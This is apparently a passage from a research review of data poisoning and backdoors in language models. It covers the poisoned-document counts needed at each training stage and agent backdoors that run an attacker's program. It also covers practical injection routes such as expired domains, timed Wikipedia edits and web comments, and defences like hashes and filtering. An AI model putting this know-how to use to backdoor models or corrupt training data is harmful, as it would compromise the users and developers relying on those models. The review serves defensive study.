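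There are two common methods of preference training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a separate reward model to score responses as the judges would. It then adjusts the language model to earn high scores, usually with an algorithm called PPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model. For a request x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, it trains the model to increase

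log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability before preference training. An attacker can poison either method by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in examples that contain a trigger.

Some developers add a training stage in which a program checks the model's answers, for instance by running the commands it writes. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this stage uses no outside preference labels, so an attacker has none to corrupt.

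Pretraining data is the easiest training data for a stranger to reach. Anyone can edit Wikipedia or post on Reddit, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They consider attacks on later training stages more powerful but less practical, because companies often check and curate the data for those stages by hand. A smaller developer may instead download a fine-tuning dataset from a public repository. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *PoisonForge*.

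*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) also considers an attacker who is a customer fine-tuning a company's model through its online service. This attacker controls the whole dataset and keeps the poisoned share small only to get past the company's moderation. In this case, a poisoning budget of 2% does not measure how much data the attacker could control.

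### A near-constant number of documents

Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on the fraction of the pretraining data that the attacker controls or on the number of poisoned documents. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount of data. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

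Every model with 250 or 500 poisoned documents in its training data learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, and no model with 100 did. The number needed is therefore between 100 and 250 at every model size, so it varies by a factor of 2.5 at most, whereas the amount of training data varied by a factor of more than 40, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

A common objection to pretraining attacks, that nobody could control a large enough fraction of the web, assumes that an attacker must poison a fixed fraction of the training data. The table shows how much the objection depends on this assumption, starting from the 250 documents that were enough to poison a model trained on 12 billion tokens. The last row extrapolates far beyond the experiments.

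| Training tokens | Documents needed if the fraction matters | Documents needed if the count matters | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 250 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion | 5,400 | 250 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion | 208,000 | 250 | 0.000004% |

Graf and colleagues estimated that an attempt to plant a document through web comments has a 0.13% chance of success. If every attempt had that chance, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to plant 250 documents and 160 million to plant 208,000. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow, because a larger dataset offers more places to plant the same number of documents. This conclusion assumes that developers with larger datasets don't also filter them better.

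The experiment favours the attacker, mainly by guaranteeing that the poisoned documents enter the training data unfiltered. This assumption matters particularly for an attack that uses gibberish, since Zhang and colleagues say that filters for improbable text may detect it. The trigger also appears unaltered in the test prompts, and the main results come from models that have had no later training. But the attacker knows nothing about the model and does not optimise the poison, so a stronger attack might need fewer than 250 documents.

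In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed somewhat more of them when many were in the same batch, perhaps because the number of separate updates on poisoned data also matters.

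The number of poisoned examples needed was nearly constant in fine-tuning too. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned to switch languages, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number does depend on other settings. Changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, moved it from 20 to 90.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and again found that adding clean data made little difference. But the added data contained only ordinary requests. The training set always had as many refusals as poisoned examples, so half of its harmful requests had harmful answers. A developer would probably include many more refusals. That may not stop the attack, since Sanderson and colleagues reached over 90% success with 90 poisoned examples and about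 4,400 refusals.

### Which behaviours survive later training

Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated an end-to-end attack, because they did not show that a backdoor survives realistic post-training. Zhang and colleagues had examined that question a year earlier. They pretrained five models, with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. The attacker controlled 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million, but did not know the architecture or the format in which the finished chatbot would receive messages. After pretraining, the models went through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation on clean data.

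| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of responses |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Preferring a certain product or false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase |

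Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if its effect is measurable compared with an unpoisoned model, which is a much lower standard than a high success rate. The gibberish attack met this standard even at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or a million tokens, which is a little over twice as much text as the 250 documents in the later study. However, all five models trained on the same number of tokens, so the experiment could not show whether the attack's effect depends on the amount of poisoned text or on its share of the training data.

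The failure of the harmful-request backdoor is not conclusive. The trigger did change the models' responses, which often became incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models, which had trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, may have been too weak to learn such a complicated pattern.

In an appendix, Souly and colleagues test the language-switching backdoor against a stand-in for safety training that teaches the model to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%, and similar training reduced it to nearly zero in Pythia. This test favours the defender, because the clean examples train the model directly against the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted may have no such examples.

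### Backdoors in agents

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that making a model output gibberish with 250 poisoned documents does not prove that the same number could make a frontier model steal data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a dangerous behaviour and found that 250 documents had no effect.

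Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, all on clean data. The attacker could only add documents to the pretraining data, up to 0.1% of the tokens, and knew nothing about the model or its later training. The attack aimed to make the agents download and run the attacker's program on the user's machine.

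The experiments used two triggers. One was a rare string, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was an ordinary string that could occur in the user's own request, so the attacker needs no access once the model is in use. The table gives final success rates for the largest model at the full 0.1% budget.

| Trigger | Average success per try (%) | Prompts with at least one success in 32 tries (%) |
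|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 50.9 | 92.7 |
| Rare string | 1.8 | 10.5 |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the figures for 32 tries, on the grounds that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times. But their 32 tries all repeat the same prompt, while real users send different ones. For a single request, the relevant figures are 50.9% and 1.8%. For 32 different requests drawn at random, the chance that the rare string works at least once is

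1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%,

which is much higher than the 10.5% in the table. The measured figure is lower because the successes were concentrated on a few vulnerable prompts.

The backdoor kept nearly all its strength through the training that followed SFT. With the ordinary string, the 32-try success rate was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% at the end. With the rare string, the rate was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%, so about 80% of the effect remained. Comparing these results with the pretrained model would be misleading, because before SFT the model had not learned the format of agent conversations and could not show the behaviour reliably.

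The way the poisoned documents were written mattered as much as the budget. A second way of writing them, with the same budget, model and ordinary trigger, reached only 3.2% in 32 tries.

The attack became much weaker with fewer documents than the full budget of roughly 500,000. With 250 documents, success was 0% in every model tested. With 2,500, it was at most 1.4% in 32 tries, or 0.07% per try. Each document had about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contain roughly 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used to plant gibberish.

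The near-constant count may not apply to this behaviour either. With the rare string and 50,000 documents, the 32-try success rate was 20.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Each figure comes from one training run, and results varied widely between runs. At the full budget, success rates for three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary string ranged from 24% to 84%.

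### Poisoning more than one stage

Sanderson and colleagues gave the attacker access to the SFT data, the preference data or both. The attacker replaced some of the developer's examples to make the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The SFT set had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals, and the poisoning rate is the share of refusals that were poisoned. A rate of 2% is therefore 90 examples, or about 0.4% of the whole set. At this rate the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time before preference training. Clean DPO or PPO then reduced its success to nearly zero.

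Poisoning the preference data as well gave very different results. These are the success rates for Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest of the four models tested, after DPO:

| Share of SFT refusals poisoned | Share of preference pairs poisoned | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8 |
| 0% | 2% | 100 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a total budget of 1.5% does better by splitting it between the SFT and preference stages. The comparison is doubtful because the total adds half a percent of the refusals, only about 22 examples, to a percentage of the preference pairs, which are a different dataset. The table does show that a little SFT poison can reduce the preference poison needed.

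The paper also describes a "single-attacker illusion", in which each attack looks negligible when tested alone. This fits its PPO results, where poisoning 5% of the reward model's data achieved almost nothing by itself but worked in the larger models when the SFT data was also poisoned. DPO is an exception, since poisoning the preference data alone succeeded 92.8% of the time.

The paper also claims that clean preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without removing it. But when a clean DPO stage came between SFT and a poisoned PPO stage, the later poison could not reactivate the backdoor. The combined attacks seem to work by preserving a backdoor through preference training, which requires access to both the SFT and preference datasets.

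The two attacks also have to use the same trigger. When separate attackers used different triggers in the SFT and preference data, the preference attack dominated under DPO, and the SFT trigger had no measurable effect after PPO. The high combined success rates therefore apply to one attacker, or several who agree on a trigger, with access to both datasets, which companies often check by hand.

Poisoning a large share of the preference data does not guarantee that an attack succeeds. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment in which 10% of the preference pairs favoured responses with a negative attitude towards AI. After DPO, both models preferred the attacker's response in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their responses to new prompts. The DPO formula suggests that this happens because training can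 widen the gap in likelihood between the two responses by making the rejected one less likely, without making the attacker's response likely enough for the model to produce it.

### PoisonForge

The attacker in PoisonForge adds 10 examples to a fine-tuning set of 1,000, or about 1%. The attack needs no trigger. The attacker wants the model to mention a chosen detail, such as a particular year or country, whenever it does a certain kind of task. The attacker cannot alter the original model, the training procedure or the order of the data.

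Sun and colleagues tested 16 versions of the attack on 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. On a poem-writing task, average success was 38.8%, and the best combination of model and attack reached 91.5%. The averages for two story-writing tasks were 22.0% and 12.3%. The poison rarely affected unrelated tasks.

The evidence on a 2% budget is limited to one model and one of the story-writing tasks. Doubling the poison from 10 to 20 examples raised the average success rate over eight versions of the attack from about 7% to 14%. The rate for one version rose from 4.8% to 28.6%, while the rate for another fell from 19.6% to 9.0%.

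The training method made a larger difference. Most of the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. In a comparison on three models, the average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when training changed all the weights. Sun and colleagues think that LoRA concentrates the poison's influence. But they also used a learning rate ten times as high for LoRA, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from LoRA itself. In the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a higher learning rate reduced the number of poisoned examples needed.

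In a separate test, average attack success fell from 38.6% to 17.7% when the models were trained to predict the instructions as well as the responses. The main experiments made six passes through the data so that the effect of so little poison would show fully. Their results are informative about developers who fine-tune in this way, but much less so about others. The models received no further training, so the study does not measure whether the attack's effect would last through it.

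### Harmless and harmful behaviours

Researchers have practical reasons to test harmless behaviours. Souly and colleagues explain that a pretrained model will normally continue a harmful text because it has not yet learned to refuse. Researchers can therefore detect a backdoor for harmful compliance only after safety training, which makes each experiment slower and more expensive. Gibberish and sudden changes of language are abnormal at every stage, so researchers can measure them during pretraining.

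The count of 250 documents comes from one of these harmless behaviours, measured before any post-training. Hu and colleagues tested a behaviour that runs an attacker's program, and the smallest pretraining budget that gave more than 2% success, even in 32 tries, was 50,000 documents. That is about 10 million tokens, 24 times as much text as in the 250 documents. The gap reflects both the different behaviour and three further stages of training, and the experiments do not separate the two causes.

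Clean post-training largely removed compliance with harmful requests in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and Sanderson and colleagues, but it did not remove the backdoor that made agents run a program. A plausible explanation is that safety training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests, which directly counter compliance, but no examples that counter running the program. If so, a developer who finds that safety training removes one backdoor cannot infer that it will remove other kinds.

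Even the agent experiment covers a simple kind of harm, because the planted command is fixed text. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to context, such as adding a different security flaw to each program the model edits.

### Do small models bound the risk for larger ones?

An early study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), reported that larger models were easier to poison. With 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified the targeted texts more than twice as often as one with 770 million. Bowen and colleagues note that another experiment in the study found the opposite for its largest model, and that the study covered only three sizes from one model family.

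Researchers fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were poisoned. On average, the larger models learned the harmful or biased behaviour faster, though the evidence for this trend was inconclusive for backdoors. The Gemma 2 family probably showed the reverse trend. All the models were fine-tuned with a variant of LoRA, and the results may differ for full fine-tuning.

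Other studies disagree about the effect of size, partly because they measure different things:

| Study | Parameters | Stage poisoned | What changed in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | Pretraining | The same number of documents was enough |
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | Pretraining | More prompt leaking, no clear trend for other behaviours |
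| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | Pretraining | Higher success after all later training |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Pretraining | Less of the effect survived SFT |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 1.7 to 8 billion | SFT and reward model | The attack worked, while the smallest model resisted it |
| Sun and colleagues | 2 to 32 billion | SFT | No significant change |

The studies disagree most about how model size affects retention. Hu and colleagues found that the largest model kept the strongest backdoor, whereas Graf and colleagues found that the share of the effect remaining after SFT fell from about 40% in their smallest model to under 15% in the two largest. Both trends could be real, because Hu and colleagues planted a command activated by a trigger, while Graf and colleagues planted a general preference.

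These results give neither an upper nor a lower bound on attack success against a much larger model, because it is a different victim model. Extending them requires an assumption about how attack success changes with model size, and the table does not support a single trend for all attacks. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but say they lacked the computing power to confirm this.

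Training length also differs. Zhang and colleagues used about a twentieth of the dataset from which they drew their text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that the damage from poison depends on how far training has progressed as well as on model size, but it measures the model's ability to predict clean text and does not test backdoors. Many developers now also train on high-quality data between pretraining and SFT, and Hu and colleagues say the effect of this stage on poison is unknown.

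Developers could measure some of this directly by planting harmless backdoors at several poisoning rates in their own large training runs, then testing which ones remain in the finished model, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

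## Measurements of how web content reaches training data

Experiments in which researchers put the poison into the training set themselves do not show how an outsider would get it there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) investigates this question. It assumes an attacker who has little money and knows nothing about the dataset beyond what its curators publish.

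### Buying expired domains

The curators of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, because distributing the images would raise storage, privacy and copyright problems. Each user downloads the images from the web. An image may have changed since the curators collected its address, so the user may train on something the curators never saw. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference split-view poisoning.

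One way to control an address in the list is to buy its domain name after the owner has let the registration lapse. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains (%) | Available for $1,000 (%, at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
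| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51 | 0.10 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Conceptual Captions (CC-3M) | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04 | 0.08 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48 | 0.32 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but even new ones have some. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its data, because collection had taken nearly a year and some of the domains collected earliest had already expired.

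An attacker who first buys the domains with the most images per dollar can control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each.

An attacker who buys a dataset's expired domains can poison only copies downloaded after the purchase. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images hosted on their domains, and if those images made up at least half of its requests to the domains. By this measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. They don't know how many of the people who downloaded the data trained a model, or whether anyone deployed one.

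They also tested whether such an attack would work, using their own copy of LAION-400M. Because an attacker cannot change the captions, they chose captions that already suited the attack and swapped only the images. All the swapped images were on domains an attacker could have bought for $1,000. With 1,000 swapped images per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the trained model gave the attacker's label to six of ten target pictures. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe. These rates are imprecise, since six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%.

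Unlike most attack experiments, this one gives the attacker only powers that anyone could buy. Its main assumption in the attacker's favour is that users don't check whether the images have changed. The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that this was true of every large dataset of the previous decade. Two of the older datasets did include the data needed for a check, but nearly all the available download programs ignored it. The assumption therefore accurately described practice at the time.

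They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. In CC-3M, only one domain had both a new owner and visibly different images, and it was showing advertisements. They found no such domain in LAION-400M.

### How well hashes work

Carlini and colleagues proposed that curators publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, so that the download program can discard any image that doesn't match. Six of the datasets have since added hashes, and the team added the check as an option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. *DataComp* (2023) introduced CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, with a hash for every image, labelled "Safeguard for data poisoning". According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), CommonPool's users still have to download the images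 from the live web, so the hashes protect them only if they run the check.

Checking hashes can remove much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing. Carlini and colleagues say that the maintainers of LAION-400M made the hashes optional because many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. The current risk therefore depends on how many users run the check, which nobody has measured.

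A hash also doesn't help if the image was already poisoned when the curators first collected it. LAION (2024) replaced LAION-5B, the parent of LAION-2B-en, with a new version to remove links to suspected child sexual abuse material, so the 2022 measurements no longer describe the current release.

### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors take less than five minutes to undo about half of the bad edits they catch. But developers usually download a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia instead of crawling the live site. A bad edit that is in place when the article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently, even if editors undo it later.

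In 2022, the process for English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. Carlini and colleagues could therefore predict when it would reach a given article:

predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time the article was copied last time − start of the last snapshot).

Most predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes. An attacker who edits too late misses the snapshot, and one who edits too early gives the editors time to undo the change. The share of edits that get in is the average over all articles of

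(1 − chance that an editor undoes the edit first) × (1 if the edit is in time, 0 if not).

They estimated this share at 6.5% or more with the best timing, using 18 months of edit records and making no edits themselves. It ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% in 35 other language editions, 22 of which were easier to poison than the English one.

Carlini and colleagues describe the result as being able to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. That would require editing every article, which they acknowledge editing limits and bans would prevent. The figure is more useful as the probability that a single edit ends up in the snapshot. At that rate, an attacker would need about 15 edits on average to poison one article and about 3,800 to poison 250, all timed to one snapshot.

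They suggested copying the articles in random order, which they estimated would protect about 90% of them, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that trusted editors could correct it. Wikimedia, the foundation that hosts the encyclopedia, has since deprecated the old snapshots and now offers new export files instead, but for another reason. Its project page, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, lists guaranteed service levels as the goal. The 6.5% figure therefore describes a system that Wikimedia is retiring, and someone would have to measure the new one to find out whether its timing is predictable.

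### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset for pretraining language models. About 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf and colleagues therefore studied an attacker who posts comments on other people's pages and doesn't know which pages a developer will use. Their method, called HALFLIFE, splits the inclusion probability into three factors:

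P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered, if captured).

They estimated each factor separately:

1. *Injectable.* They searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl for comment sections and found them on 3.4%.
2. *Captured.* In saved copies of these pages, they replaced the existing comments with their own text, which averaged about 38 words. They then ran a program that extracts the main text of a page. The planted text survived in 71.9% of cases.
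3. *Not filtered.* They applied the Dolma 3 filters in order. General rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, language filters kept 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Together these filters kept 5.5%.

The result is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) At that rate, planting the 250 documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment takes about 190,000 attempts (250 / 0.0013).

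Most of these attempts take very little work, because 96.6% are visits to pages without a comment section. A posted comment's chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so the attacker must post about 6,300 comments to get 250 into the dataset.

Filtering therefore doesn't make the threat negligible. Removing 94.5% of the poisoned pages means the attacker has to do 18 times as much work, which would probably deter someone who posts by hand but not someone who automates the work. To make the attack impractical, a developer or website would have to make each comment much harder to post or much less likely to reach the training data.

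Poisoned pages also passed the filters only slightly less often than pages with their original comments (5.5% compared with 7.2%), a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters score whole pages, so a short comment usually has little influence on the result. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because the same comment on two pages does not make the pages duplicates.

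Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison is a misleading measure of one attacker's reach because it assumes a planted comment on every page in Common Crawl that has a comment section.

### How far the estimate could be off

The first factor is probably too high for an attacker without accounts, because it counts every page with a comment section. In an appendix, Graf and colleagues report that only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages, or 23%, accepted comments from people without an account. These counts must come from a different sample, since the main sample had fewer pages in total. If the same share applies to the main sample, the inclusion probability falls to 0.03% and the number of attempts rises to about 820,000.

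A form that looks open may still have a spam filter or a moderator behind it, which the saved page wouldn't show. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own copies of a website, to avoid harming real ones. If nine out of ten comments disappeared before a crawler arrived, the attacker would have to post 63,000 comments instead of 6,300.

The estimate also leaves out the chance that the crawler visits at all. Every page in the sample was already in Common Crawl, but an attacker has to post before the crawler's next visit and can't be sure there will be one.

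The figure of 250 documents also may not apply to comments, because those documents averaged nearly 1,700 tokens each, while a comment of 38 words has only about 50. If the amount of text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need 8,400 comments in the dataset to match them, and would have to post about 210,000 to get that many included. Neither study tested whether 250 texts as short as a comment are enough to plant a backdoor.

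### Advertisements

Graf and colleagues found that buying programmatic advertisements doesn't work as a way to poison training data, even though anyone can pay to put text on thousands of websites this way. Automated networks place these advertisements on pages without the site owner approving each one.

Of more than a million advertising slots examined on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl, about 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement. Advertisements normally appear only when a browser runs a page's code, and Common Crawl saves pages without running their code.

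Some crawlers run the code, so Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser. Most of the slots then filled, but 76% held a frame from another website, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page. Another 5.6% contained text in the page itself. The researchers inspected this text and found only automatic suggestions from Google and stray computer code, none of it from an advertiser.

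The attacker thus has access to the page but almost no chance of getting content into the training data. This result does not apply to sponsored articles and other advertisements that the site owner approves, because Graf and colleagues did not examine them.

### Poison in rewritten text

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects the four kinds of poison that Zhang, Rando and colleagues used in their pretraining experiments. They inserted each kind into at least 250 pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph.

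| Kind of poison | Documents in which it survived (%) |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2 |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | 1.0 |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | 6.7 for the trigger, 70.0 for the answer |
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3 |

A backdoor doesn't work without its trigger, so the high survival rate of the harmful answers is of little use to the attacker. A false or biased claim needs no trigger and can survive rewording.

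If a developer trained only on rewritten text, the attacker would have to post about 530,000 comments to get 250 intact examples of the gibberish backdoor into the dataset, but only about 9,700 to get 250 intact examples of the biased claims. The figure of 250 applies to the gibberish backdoor, and biased claims may need a different number. The survival rates also come from one model with one set of instructions.

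### Poison that people have already put online

HALFLIFE covers one set of filters and simulated poison. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies the output of tools that opponents of AI already run on the web. One tool, Poison Fountain, gives crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Another, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages.

They ran samples through their own reproductions of the filtering processes behind three open text datasets:

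| Text | Kept by FineWeb (%) | Kept by C4 (%) | Kept by DCLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary pages from Common Crawl | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 |

FineWeb and C4 kept more of the Poison Fountain text than of the ordinary pages, mainly because only 28% of the ordinary pages were in English. The filters removed much of the Poison Fountain text because it resembles technical documentation, not because it contains errors.

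The estimate for comments depends heavily on the choice of filters. Filters usually keep or remove a comment along with its page, so the survival rate of ordinary pages is a rough substitute for HALFLIFE's third factor. At C4's rate of 15.3%, the attacker would need about 67,000 attempts to get 250 documents through. At DCLM's 0.2%, which is based on only about four surviving pages out of 1,904 tested, the attacker would need around five million. Strict filtering therefore makes the attack harder, but it also removes most of the good data. The DCLM process kept only 1.2% of a sample from the finished FineWeb dataset.

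Code was harder to filter. The process that prepares training data for StarCoder2, a programming model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Two thirds of the poisoned code that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked by hand contained errors. But the process takes its code from public repositories, so the high survival rate applies only if someone uploads the poisoned code to one.

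They also tested three published poisoning attacks alongside clean versions of the same data. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. This agrees with the small difference Graf and colleagues found between planted and ordinary comments, and suggests that ordinary quality filters provide little specific protection against poison.

Common Crawl had already archived some of the tools' output. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found eight public addresses that people had described as serving such material, and searched for them in the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026. Three addresses, all belonging to the tools' own developers, had output in the archive, totalling 564 different documents. The other five had none; the reasons included blocking AI crawlers and limiting the number of requests. These results give some idea of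 the factor that HALFLIFE leaves out, since even a page designed for crawlers may never enter the archive.

The researchers searched two crawls from 2025 in which Common Crawl had captured 36 pages of the Nepenthes maze, and found one of those pages in the released version of FineWeb. That is 2.8%, close to the 3.0% that their reproduction of the filters had predicted for archived Nepenthes pages. This is a useful check on the simulation, although one page in 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 15%. They did not train a model on any Nepenthes output, so its effect is unknown.

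FineWeb and its multilingual successor also contain a lot of persuasive text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from the two datasets. Most of these articles are ordinary publishing rather than attempts at poisoning. The count does not show what fraction of such articles survive filtering, but it confirms that standard filters let through fluent text with a political purpose.

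### Filtering by source

If filters can't recognise poison by its content, developers can select data by its source. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose training data excluded websites on public and custom lists of disinformation sources. Such a list can exclude a website that an attacker owns, but not an attacker's comment on a respectable page.

Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting a page's text, or giving less weight to pages that let anyone post. Reliably removing comments would reduce the second factor in HALFLIFE, and therefore the inclusion probability, to almost zero, however well the poison imitates normal writing. The developer would also lose the useful discussions. Websites could reduce the first factor by requiring accounts or limiting how fast people can post.

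Nobody outside the AI companies knows how well these measurements apply to commercial models. Graf and colleagues used Common Crawl as a substitute for the companies' own crawlers, which may visit different pages at different intervals. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues note that the companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch or what they keep. A company's filters could be stricter than DCLM's or looser than C4's.

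### Do planted comments change the model?

Graf and colleagues pretrained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data that contained biased claims about three pairs of rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. An unbiased model would score about 50%. For the largest model, the poison raised the score by these amounts, in percentage points:

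| Poison as a share of training tokens | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The shifts that remain after fine-tuning could be chance, because they don't grow steadily with the dose and each score comes from only 20 test items per pair of rivals. The table covers claims written as a conversation between a user and an assistant. When the poison had no labels marking the question and answer, the shift in the largest model fell from 18.2 points to −0.3.

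The 0.1% in this experiment is a share of tokens and is unrelated to the 0.13% chance that an attempt succeeds. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.1% is 52 million tokens, or roughly a million comments of average length. If each comment has a 4% chance of inclusion, an attacker would have to post about 26 million comments to reach that share.

A much smaller attack might be enough to bias the pretrained model. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so it is possible to compare models that saw similar amounts of poison in datasets of very different sizes:

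| Poisoned tokens | Model's parameters | Share of training tokens | Shift after pretraining (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |

The shift depended mainly on the amount of poison and hardly at all on its share of the data, much as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. At average comment length, 280,000 tokens is about 5,700 comments in the dataset, and an attacker would have to post about 140,000 comments to get that many included. Fine-tuning then reduced the shift in the 709-million-parameter model from 11.1 points to 1.5.

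## Practitioner surveys and reported incidents

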